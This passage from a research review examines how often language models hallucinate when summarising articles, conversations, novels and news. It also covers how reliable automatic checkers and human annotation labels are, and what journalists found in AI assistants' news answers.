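| Unwanted | A clear hallucination that readers would not accept | "The Earth was believed flat." | "The Earth was flat." |
| Benign | A clear hallucination, but one that general knowledge, common sense or logic supports | "President Biden visited Japan today" | "Joe Biden was in Japan today." |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | A train was 2 hours 45 minutes late. | The delay was "almost 3 hours". |

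Adding "Joe" is like adding "Jean-Claude" to a summary about Mr Juncker, and a separate label lets readers of the results decide for themselves whether such additions are faults. But the benign category covers more than true additions. In another example, a passage gives the share of minority students at the University of Mississippi and the number of countries its students come from, and the summary says the student body is diverse. Maynez and colleagues might not have counted this as a hallucination, because a reader could infer it from the passage.

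Annotators' agreement on whether a summary was faithful or contained unwanted hallucinations, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75. It fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was a third category and benign hallucinations counted as faithful. Both figures were calculated after a second round, in which annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked independently, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

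### Results by model

In the table, each summary has the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it, which is the strictest way of combining the labels.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
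| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56.0% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 65.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| Command R | 68.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 77.3% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

Each model wrote only 75 summaries, so GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo in the first column is three summaries. The gap between GPT-4o and the models at the bottom is too large to be due to chance.

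Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ranks seventh if all hallucinations do. In 16 of its 75 summaries, the worst fault was a benign hallucination.

The strict voting rule made little difference. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) used the worst label that a majority of annotators supported, and found an unwanted hallucination in 53% of summaries, compared with 57% under the strict rule. The figures are probably so close because the annotators had already discussed their disagreements.

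### Why detectors did little better than guessing

The researchers tested whether detectors could identify summaries with unwanted or questionable hallucinations. The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check a summary one claim at a time, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, where guessing would score 50%. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it scored 56.2% with a simple prompt and 52.2% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Three MiniCheck models scored between 50% and 55%.

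The selection of summaries partly explains these low scores. If three detectors accept a summary and two reject it, at least two of the five must be wrong. This particularly disadvantages the detectors that the researchers used for the selection. But o1-mini, a reasoning model that they did not use for the selection, still scored only 61.2%. For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector had accepted as faithful.

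Tamber and colleagues got much better results by showing the judge, alongside each summary, nine others of the same passage with the errors that people had marked in them. As the judge, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and accepted 176 of 203 faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best ordinary detector scored 69% on the same labels. The annotated examples show where models tend to go wrong in a particular passage, so the method only works for passages whose summaries people have already annotated.

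### Interviews and meetings

Conversations are harder to summarise than news articles, because a model has to keep track of who is asking, answering or giving an opinion. *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, drawn at random from transcripts of 800 to 1,200 words. Because of the random selection, its error rates are closer to those in ordinary use than FaithBench's are.

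Five models each wrote three summaries of every transcript, each on a different topic. Some topics were central to the conversation and others came up only in passing. Professional linguists judged every sentence, and the researchers used the conjunctive rule to label whole summaries. The table gives the share of unfaithful summaries.

| Model | Interviews: main topics | Interviews: minor topics | Meetings: main topics | Meetings: minor topics |
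|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.2% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 19.8% |
| WizardLM 30B | 35.9% | 48.2% | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| WizardLM 13B | 35.9% | 44.4% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
| WizardLM 7B | 49.6% | 54.8% | 35.6% | 49.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 42.7% | 55.4% | 33.0% | 58.0% |

Error rates are much lower per sentence than per summary. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on main topics, 8.8% of sentences about interviews and 4.4% of those about meetings were unfaithful. Summaries in the study averaged 2.7 sentences. If errors occur independently, about 22% of interview summaries and 11% of meeting summaries would contain at least one unfaithful sentence, which is almost identical to the observed rates.

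Every model made more errors when the topic was minor. The transcript then contained little to summarise, and the four open models often added information from outside it. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely to include material on other topics, and occasionally wrote that the document did not discuss the topic. Asking for a summary of something that a document barely covers therefore seems likely to produce hallucinations.

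### Whole books

Paying people to read a novel just to check a summary of it would cost too much, so *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) recruited 14 people who had already read one or more new novels for pleasure. The study used 26 books published in 2023 or 2024, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The books averaged about 121,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

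Five models summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. Readers judged each claim with the book at hand and explained their decisions. Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours on average.

| Model | Tokens read at a time | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
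| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

These percentages are shares of claims, and the share of summaries that are faithful throughout would be lower. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, of which about two were not fully faithful. If each claim independently had a 91% chance of being faithful, about 11% of its summaries would be faithful throughout.

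Claude 3 Opus could read most of the books in one go, whereas GPT-4 summarised short sections and combined the summaries in stages, which gives more chances for error. But GPT-4 Turbo read up to 100,000 tokens at a time and did no better than GPT-4, so the amount of text read at once can't fully explain the difference. Claude's figures also leave out two books for which it failed to combine the partial summaries.

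Automatic checking was also unreliable. The best method that Kim and colleagues tried had Claude 3 Opus read the whole book to check each claim, and it still did badly at identifying unfaithful ones. Half of the unfaithful claims they analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. For example, one summary said that a character, Roman Kitt, was under pressure from his father to join the family business. The reader rejected this because the father pays bribes to get Roman his dream job.

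### What the errors look like now

In 2020, a summariser could turn Zac Goldsmith into "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". When summarisers make errors in these later studies, they more often name the right people and events but misstate how they are related. In one *FaithBench* passage, "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and *Hourglass* is James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o wrote that the song is on Taylor's album, a connection the passage doesn't make.

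Tang and colleagues sorted the errors in their summaries by type, and several of the types involve changes that would be easy to miss:

- **Opinion stated as fact:** A summary said that airlines had "forfeited the right to self-regulate". This was the view of one person in the interview.
- **Overstatement:** A ruling that could allow students to graduate became one that had allowed it.
- **Wrong attribution:** A summary described an existing fleet as over budget and overdue. In the transcript, that description applies to the fleet meant to replace it.
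- **Faulty reasoning:** Three carmakers planned to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and the summary gave the total as 300,000.

A checker that looks for unfamiliar names would catch none of these errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* also says that language-model summaries commonly change quantities, reverse causes and put events in the wrong order, particularly in claims that require reasoning or combine several points.

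A summary can also have the wrong emphasis even when every statement in it is correct. In the study of novels, even the strongest models gave too much attention to events near the end of a book and too little to the beginning. Readers also often complained that summaries left out important events or themes. Someone who hadn't read the book would have no way of noticing either problem.

The change since 2020 is hard to measure, because none of these studies applied the same categories to old and new summaries. Recent models do still invent material. Some models in FaithBench hallucinated more on short passages than on long ones, and in a sample of these cases, they had often added information from outside the passage. *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a similar problem in summaries of clinical trials. One annotator scored 51 pairs of outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear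 violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the worst average, at 1.55, followed by the accuracy of numerical results, at 2.29. The exact scores don't mean much with only one annotator, but unsupported claims were the main fault by a wide margin.

### Human evidence on the models of 2026

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, from June 2026, is the most recent human evaluation of long-document summaries. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 on material including Chinese web novels and European Union laws in 24 languages. On samples of 24 documents each, the existing human summaries scored higher for faithfulness than the models' average, by 0.34 points out of 5 for the novels and 0.38 for the laws. As with BART's scores in SummEval, these averages can't be converted into error rates.

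The researchers also tested whether better instructions would help. With the normal prompt, human summaries were more faithful in 68% of comparisons. This fell to 65% when the models first listed the main claims and the evidence for them, and to 64% when they checked and revised their own drafts. These differences are small for a test with 120 documents and could be due to chance.

Two other studies from 2026 do not supply the missing error rates. *LongNovel* (2026) is about detecting hallucinations in summaries of texts of up to 100,000 tokens. Half of the 600 summaries in its test set contain hallucinations, but the researchers chose that proportion and created many of the errors by having language models alter accurate human summaries. Models also did much of the labelling, though people revised the test set. The study can therefore show how well checkers detect hallucinations, but not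 how often summarisers produce them.

The other, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), covers summaries of news articles. GPT-5.5 labelled whether the article supported each sentence, and its labels matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences. This check is useful, but people labelled only 90 of the summaries.

No published study appears to give human-annotated error rates for the models in the 2026 comparison or for later models. Even *SHAM-Bench* (October 2026), which was intended to combine all available datasets in which people marked hallucinated spans, relies on FaithBench for summaries by models that are now two years old.

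### Vectara's leaderboard and its harder documents

For newer models, the most widely used figures come from a leaderboard run by Vectara, a vendor. Each language model summarises the same set of articles, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores every summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations. The published rate excludes articles that the language model declined to summarise.

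By 2025, the best models' scores on the original articles were too close to tell the models apart. Vectara announced a replacement set at the end of that year, according to Cottrill Research's *AI Hallucination Benchmark Resources Added to Index Collection*. It has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for a computer chip. Vectara keeps the set private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on it.

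Rates rose sharply with the new articles, so a model's rate can go up because the test has changed, even if its summaries have not got worse. Rates were also generally higher for long or complex texts. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Among more capable models, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%.

The original version of the leaderboard ranked the ten FaithBench models in roughly the same order as the human annotators did, which is some evidence that its rankings are meaningful. The rates are less certain, because they depend on how often HHEM is wrong. Tamber and colleagues tested the free version of HHEM on summaries from three other datasets and found a balanced accuracy between 64% and 77%. The leaderboard now uses a commercial version, and Vectara's announcement of the new articles reports no comparison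 with human labels.

HHEM's mistakes could also affect some models' rates more than others. Suppose two models each hallucinate in 4% of their summaries, and HHEM catches 70% of them. If it wrongly flags 1% of the first model's faithful summaries and 10% of the second's, their published rates will be about 4% and 12%. This could happen if the second model paraphrases more, since checkers tend to make more mistakes on rewritten text. The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shows that HHEM seldom flags that model's faithful summaries, but it may flag Gemini 3 Pro's more often. To find out, people would need to label a sample of both models' summaries by hand.

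## Errors in the human labels themselves

Researchers test automatic checkers against human labels, which they treat as the correct answers. Where annotators gave one verdict on a whole summary, researchers assume that the annotators applied the conjunctive rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people often accept a summary that is mostly right, a tendency they call *averaging bias*.

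### Minimum and mean

Suppose the source supports two of a summary's three sentences. Each supported sentence scores 1 and the unsupported one scores 0. The conjunctive rule takes the minimum score, 0, so the summary counts as unfaithful. The mean is (1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.67, which a lenient rater might treat as good enough.

A single label for the whole summary doesn't show how the rater arrived at it. Zhang and colleagues therefore used five open-weight language models as judges, and tested the labels in three steps:

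1. Each judge reads the source with one summary sentence at a time, and labels that sentence 1 or 0.
2. The researchers combine the labels for each summary, once by the minimum and once by the mean.
3. They calculate how closely each result correlates with the human labels across a benchmark.

If raters reject every summary that contains an unfaithful sentence, and a judge scores each sentence correctly, the minimum sentence score always equals the human label, and their correlation is 1. The mean score does slightly worse because it gives partial credit to summaries that the raters reject. For three-sentence summaries in which each sentence independently has a 90% chance of being faithful, the mean's correlation with the label is 0.95. If the mean does at least as well as the minimum, that suggests the raters were not applying this rule.

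The test covers four benchmarks. AggreFact-CNN has 1,017 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles. AggreFact-Other has 644 texts from the rest of LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* assembled from sources that include search-engine answers and Wikipedia claims. DiverSumm has 563 summaries of material such as research papers and government reports, and these summaries average more than eight sentences. HaluEval has 20,000 summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles.

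### How the judges' mistakes affect the test

The mean could also outperform the minimum because the judges make mistakes. One false alarm lowers the minimum from 1 to 0, but lowers the mean of a three-sentence summary only to 0.67. In the example above, if a judge gets 10% of sentences wrong, both correlations drop to about 0.59, so the two would tie even if the raters applied the rule perfectly.

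Zhang and colleagues answer this objection with an error threshold, the judge error rate at which the minimum and mean would correlate equally well with labels from strict raters. Below this threshold, the judges' mistakes are not enough to explain a higher correlation for the mean. The threshold depends on the lengths of the summaries and the share of sentences that are faithful. To estimate that share and the judges' error rates, an annotator labelled every sentence in 25 summaries from each benchmark.

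The threshold was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. For the other two benchmarks, the calculation found no threshold below 50%. The judges' measured error rates were 12% to 16% on AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% on AggreFact-Other, so all the judges passed.

The judges passed less comfortably than the paper's main text suggests. The main text puts every judge's 95% confidence interval below the threshold, but the detailed results give upper limits of 22% to 26% on AggreFact-CNN. The threshold is also uncertain, because the share of faithful sentences comes from only 25 summaries. In the example with 90% faithful sentences, the threshold would be about 10%, lower than any judge's error rate on AggreFact-CNN.

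The calculation also assumes that judges are as likely to accept an unfaithful sentence as to reject a faithful one. But the prompt's instruction to reject a sentence when in doubt encourages judges to reject faithful sentences, the error that makes the minimum least reliable.

### Results on the four benchmarks

Each cell gives the correlation with the human label for the minimum, then for the mean.

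| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

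The mean gave the higher correlation for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. On AggreFact-CNN the two correlations differ by at most about 0.02, and each has a margin of error of 0.07 to 0.10. With the judges' probabilities instead of yes/no labels, the mean gave the higher correlation for four judges on AggreFact-CNN but only two on DiverSumm.

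A near tie doesn't show whether the raters applied the rule or averaged. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from averaging. The evidence for averaging therefore comes mainly from AggreFact-Other and HaluEval.

### Where the benchmark labels came from

In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) labelled summaries without using annotators. They took 10,000 reference summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, assumed that they were faithful, and had ChatGPT write false versions of each one and pick the most plausible. People labelled a different part of the dataset, 5,000 of ChatGPT's answers to general requests.

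A HaluEval label therefore records whether a summary is the original reference or ChatGPT's false version. The benchmark provides the largest and most precise result in the study, but it doesn't measure how people judge summaries. The mean may perform best on HaluEval because a reference with one stray line still has a high average, while a summary that ChatGPT wrote to be false may have errors in several sentences. Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix how the labels were made, but still count the result as evidence about human labels.

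AggreFact-Other has human labels, but over half of its texts are answers to experts' questions, not summaries. The software that split the texts into sentences produced many fragments. In the hand-labelled sample, the annotator marked 54% of the "sentences" as unclear and excluded them from the judges' error rates. The judges still had to label such fragments in the main test. If a judge rejects a fragment in an otherwise faithful two-sentence answer, the answer's minimum sentence score falls to 0 and its mean to 0.5.

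Another result suggests that this happened often. Zhang and colleagues also tried the *maximum*, which accepts a text if any of its sentences is faithful. This is a poor way to rate a text, but on AggreFact-Other it correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five judges. False alarms would produce this pattern, because a false alarm on one sentence can lower the minimum but can't lower the maximum if another sentence passes.

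In the other two benchmarks, many labels come from judgements about parts of a summary rather than the whole. About 61% of AggreFact-CNN comes from three datasets, PolyTope, FRANK and CLIFF, whose annotators marked individual errors or sentences. For just over half of DiverSumm, the original score was the percentage of faithful sentences, and a summary counted as faithful only if it scored 100%. These labels can still be wrong, but a rater's overall impression of the summary is less likely to be the cause.

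### Errors in summaries labelled faithful

Zhang and colleagues also looked for specific mistakes in the labels. They identified the summaries labelled faithful in which all five judges had rejected at least one sentence, and an annotator checked the rejected sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences reviewed | Confirmed unfaithful |
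|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 28 | 22 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 27 | 24 (89%) |

Some of the confirmed errors are factual. One summary in AggreFact-CNN said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said the manager was six games from winning the title. Others are leftover text. At least three of the five confirmed errors in DiverSumm were lines such as "This report will be updated as events warrant", which a rater could reasonably ignore. In HaluEval, the confirmed errors are flaws in the journalists' highlights, which no annotator had approved.

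The samples are small, and the paper's own authors reviewed them. The software hid the judges' verdicts, but the reviewers labelled only sentences that every judge had rejected, so they could infer the verdicts. Even so, some summaries labelled faithful clearly contain errors.

However, they need not result from averaging, because a rater can apply the conjunctive rule and still overlook an error. If a rater has a 60% chance of noticing each error, a summary with one error will pass 40% of the time, one with two errors 16%, and one with three errors 6%. The labels would then depend on the number of errors, much as the mean does, even though the rater never knowingly accepted one. The test can't distinguish tolerance from oversight. Clearer instructions might reduce tolerance, but reducing oversight requires more raters or checking one sentence at a time.

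A follow-up by Zhang and colleagues suggests that errors missed by annotators affect the labels. They used a language model to split human-labelled sentences from TofuEval and the study by Min and colleagues into about five smaller claims each. The mean of the claim scores again performed better than the minimum for every judge. One TofuEval sentence labelled faithful referred to Resolution 20-0386, but the number in the transcript is 21-0386. The linguist who accepted the sentence probably missed the difference.

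But the judges' mistakes are an even bigger problem here, because more claims mean more chances of a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate an error threshold for this test. When they reviewed 20 sentences in which all five judges had rejected a claim, they confirmed an error in only nine.

A better test would have one group label whole summaries and a similar group label each sentence of the same summaries. If averaging bias is real, it also affects how researchers rank checkers. The simpler version of SummaC averages its sentence scores, so it could agree well with biased labels without being good at finding errors.

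### Relabelling examples that models dispute

Other researchers have used language models to find labels that may be wrong, then had people check them. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this for 160 examples from each of four datasets in the TRUE benchmark, including the set of XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 labelled every example. Where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers reread the example without seeing either label.

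The models disagreed with 39% of the XSum labels. The researchers found 17% of the labels wrong, so they agreed with the models in about 43% of those cases. In one case, police had stopped a 15-year-old who was driving a tractor as a taxi for his drunk friends. The summary said he was seen "driving a taxi on a night taxi", and the original label was "faithful".

Across the four datasets, 6% to 21% of labels were wrong. Of these, 58% should have been "faithful", so the original annotators were too strict more often than too lenient. When the two researchers discussed their own disagreements, 69% of the resulting changes were from "faithful" to "unfaithful", usually because one of them had missed an error that the other had found.

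Correcting the labels changed how well the checkers appeared to perform. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while a small model trained on the original labels fell from second place to eighth out of nine. The correction method itself accounts for some of GPT-4's gain, because the researchers changed a label only when it conflicted with an answer that GPT-4 had helped to produce. If the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, nobody rechecked the example.

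*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study, covering 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, 11 of them in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models checked each example, and other models screened their reasoning. People then read the 344 examples still in dispute and judged 117 mislabelled (6.7% of the full set) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). One ambiguous case depended on whether a reader would know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.

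Most of the corrections for CNN/Daily Mail went against what averaging bias predicts. The sample began with 47 summaries labelled faithful and 47 labelled unfaithful. After relabelling, 62 were faithful, 21 were unfaithful and the rest were ambiguous, so at least 15 of the 47 "unfaithful" labels (about a third) had changed to "faithful". The sample's equal split overstates how common this mistake is in LLM-AggreFact, where about 90% of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries are labelled faithful.

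However, because so few summaries are labelled unfaithful, mistakes in those labels greatly affect balanced accuracy. If a third of the 57 "unfaithful" labels in the CNN/Daily Mail checker tests are wrong, a perfect checker would flag only 38 of the 57 and have a balanced accuracy of about 83%. Some of the errors that GauntletScore and other checkers appeared to miss may be labelling mistakes.

### The 2026 adjudication study

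*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, published in May 2026, describes a similar exercise with newer models. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 235 CNN/Daily Mail summaries from the QAGS study and all 1,600 from SummEval. Two of the researchers then adjudicated all 41 QAGS cases and the first 100 of 242 SummEval cases in which the models and the dataset label did not all agree.

The adjudicators saw the dataset label, each model's reason, and the words each model marked as hallucinated. They worked separately at first and agreed on 88% of the QAGS cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. They then discussed the rest, and if they still disagreed, the final label was the majority among their two labels, the two models' labels and the dataset label.

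When GPT-5 Mini and Gemini both contradicted the dataset's label, the final label matched the models in 15 of 21 QAGS cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. Relabelling QAGS raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96%. The share of SummEval summaries labelled unfaithful rose from 18.4% to 20.5%, but that figure appears to count only the 100 cases reviewed. If the other 142 were relabelled in the same proportions, the share would be about 23.5%.

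The results depended heavily on the models' assessments of the summary. The table combines cases where one or both models contradicted the dataset, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What the model or models did | QAGS: model upheld | SummEval: model upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a hallucination in a summary labelled faithful | 16 of 17 | 56 of 61 |
| Accepted a summary labelled unfaithful | 6 of 24 | 22 of 39 |

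The adjudicators usually sided with whoever had reported a hallucination. This could mean that annotators often overlook errors that are obvious once someone points them out. It could also mean that adjudicators find it hard to reject a specific report of an error when it comes with a reason.

### Whether people defer to a model's verdict

Experiments on other tasks show that such deference can be strong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowd workers chose themes for 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19. Without help, the workers' majority choices overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%.

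Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 answers against both sets of human labels. The F1 score, which combines how many themes GPT-4 found with how many of its choices were right, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The effect on faithfulness labels may be smaller, because choosing themes is more subjective than checking a summary, but the older summarisation dataset that Min and colleagues rechecked shows that it can happen in summarisation too.

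Many of the corrections in the 2026 study are probably right. The adjudicators did not simply copy the models, since they rejected GPT-5 Mini's answer in 18 of the 22 cases where it alone disagreed with the dataset. A reported hallucination is also fairly easy to verify, because the reader can look for the particular words or facts in the article.

Still, the design favoured the models. If both models contradicted the dataset and the adjudicators remained split, the models' answer won by three votes to two. Nahum and colleagues' experts, who didn't see the models' answers, agreed with the models far less often. The two studies used different models and mostly different data, so deference to the models may explain only part of the gap. The people in Seo and colleagues' study could have been influenced too, since their task was to decide whether a model's reasoning was correct. To measure the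 effect, researchers could mix in convincing but false claims that a label is wrong and count how many the adjudicators accept.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind had crowd workers use web searches to check whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were factual. The workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI checker. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the checker.

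Jain and colleagues tested ten ways of helping workers with these difficult sentences. Showing the AI's label, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy on the full set reached 91.3% when workers with this evidence handled the difficult sentences and the AI handled the others. The benefit disappeared as the workers gained experience.

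For summaries, the equivalent would be to show raters the relevant source passages without a verdict. Hiding the model's answer completely, as Nahum and colleagues did, prevents raters from deferring to it but leaves them to find every error themselves. Jain and colleagues cite research supporting a compromise, in which people make their own decision before they see the AI's advice.

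## AI news summaries in public use and their effect on readers

In annotation studies, paid raters compare each summary with its source document, but people who get news from AI usually see only the summary. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) describes an international Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news, up three percentage points from 2025. Among respondents under 35, the share was 16%. Other people see AI summaries without asking for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that across nine countries an average of 20% of people had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week.

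In late 2024, Apple began using AI to condense news alerts on iPhones into a line or two, shown under the news organisation's own name. An alert that appeared to come from the BBC falsely reported that the man accused of murdering a US health insurance executive had shot himself. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps.

### How answering a question differs from summarising an article

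Apple's software condensed text that news organisations had supplied. When someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT about the news, it usually searches the web for its own sources, selects some pages, writes an answer from them and attaches links. Each step can go wrong, so an answer can be false even if the model reports every page faithfully.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, has examples of several such failures:

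- **An outdated page:** Asked about bird flu in 2025, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. An answer like this can be faithful to its source but not factual.
- **An irrelevant page:** Asked in May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. One of its links led to the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, which does not support the claim.
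- **A misread page:** Google's Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

An annotation study that gives models the article to summarise can measure how often they make errors like the one about tariffs, but not how often an assistant will choose a page that is 19 years out of date.

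### What journalists found in the assistants' answers

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries took part in the study, working in 14 languages. They put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions were real ones from audiences, such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

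The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers on five criteria, and rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each one:

- **Accuracy:** whether the facts are right, and whether direct quotes match the cited source.
- **Sourcing:** whether the sources that the assistant provides support its claims.
- **Opinion and fact:** whether it is clear which statements are someone's opinion.
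- **Editorialisation:** whether the assistant adds words that imply a judgement not found in the source.
- **Context:** whether a reader who isn't an expert gets enough information to avoid being misled.

At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most common in sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

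| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini's problems with sources did much to raise the overall figure to 45%, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. On accuracy alone, the four were almost equal, with significant issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

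The sourcing and accuracy figures measure something different from the hallucination rates in the annotation studies. The sourcing criterion is the closest to faithfulness, but an answer without sources fails it even if every statement is true. The accuracy criterion mostly tests whether the answer is factual, so an assistant that faithfully repeats an outdated article would fail it but could still pass on sourcing.

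Asking assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material probably added to the sourcing problems, because an assistant may cite that broadcaster even when it has nothing relevant. Most people don't phrase their questions this way. The raters were also judging how technology companies treat journalism from the raters' own employers, and the EBU used the results to call for regulation. The raters knew the material well but may have been stricter than other readers.

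A different set of 30 questions could also have given a very different overall rate. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers about a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, which had kept changing. The rate was only 9% for answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 football World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test on its own six months earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, a drop too large to be mostly chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. The first test used paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

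No 2026 round of the study appears to be public. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the October 2025 results. Those results cover GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are short texts written from web pages, with links to those pages. Google places them above the ordinary search results whether or not anyone wants them, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts the number of monthly AI Overviews users at 2.5 billion.

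For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. A language model (Grok 4.1 Fast) split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
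|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. (one page gave that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | Tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale at AXS | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it) | 2.7% |
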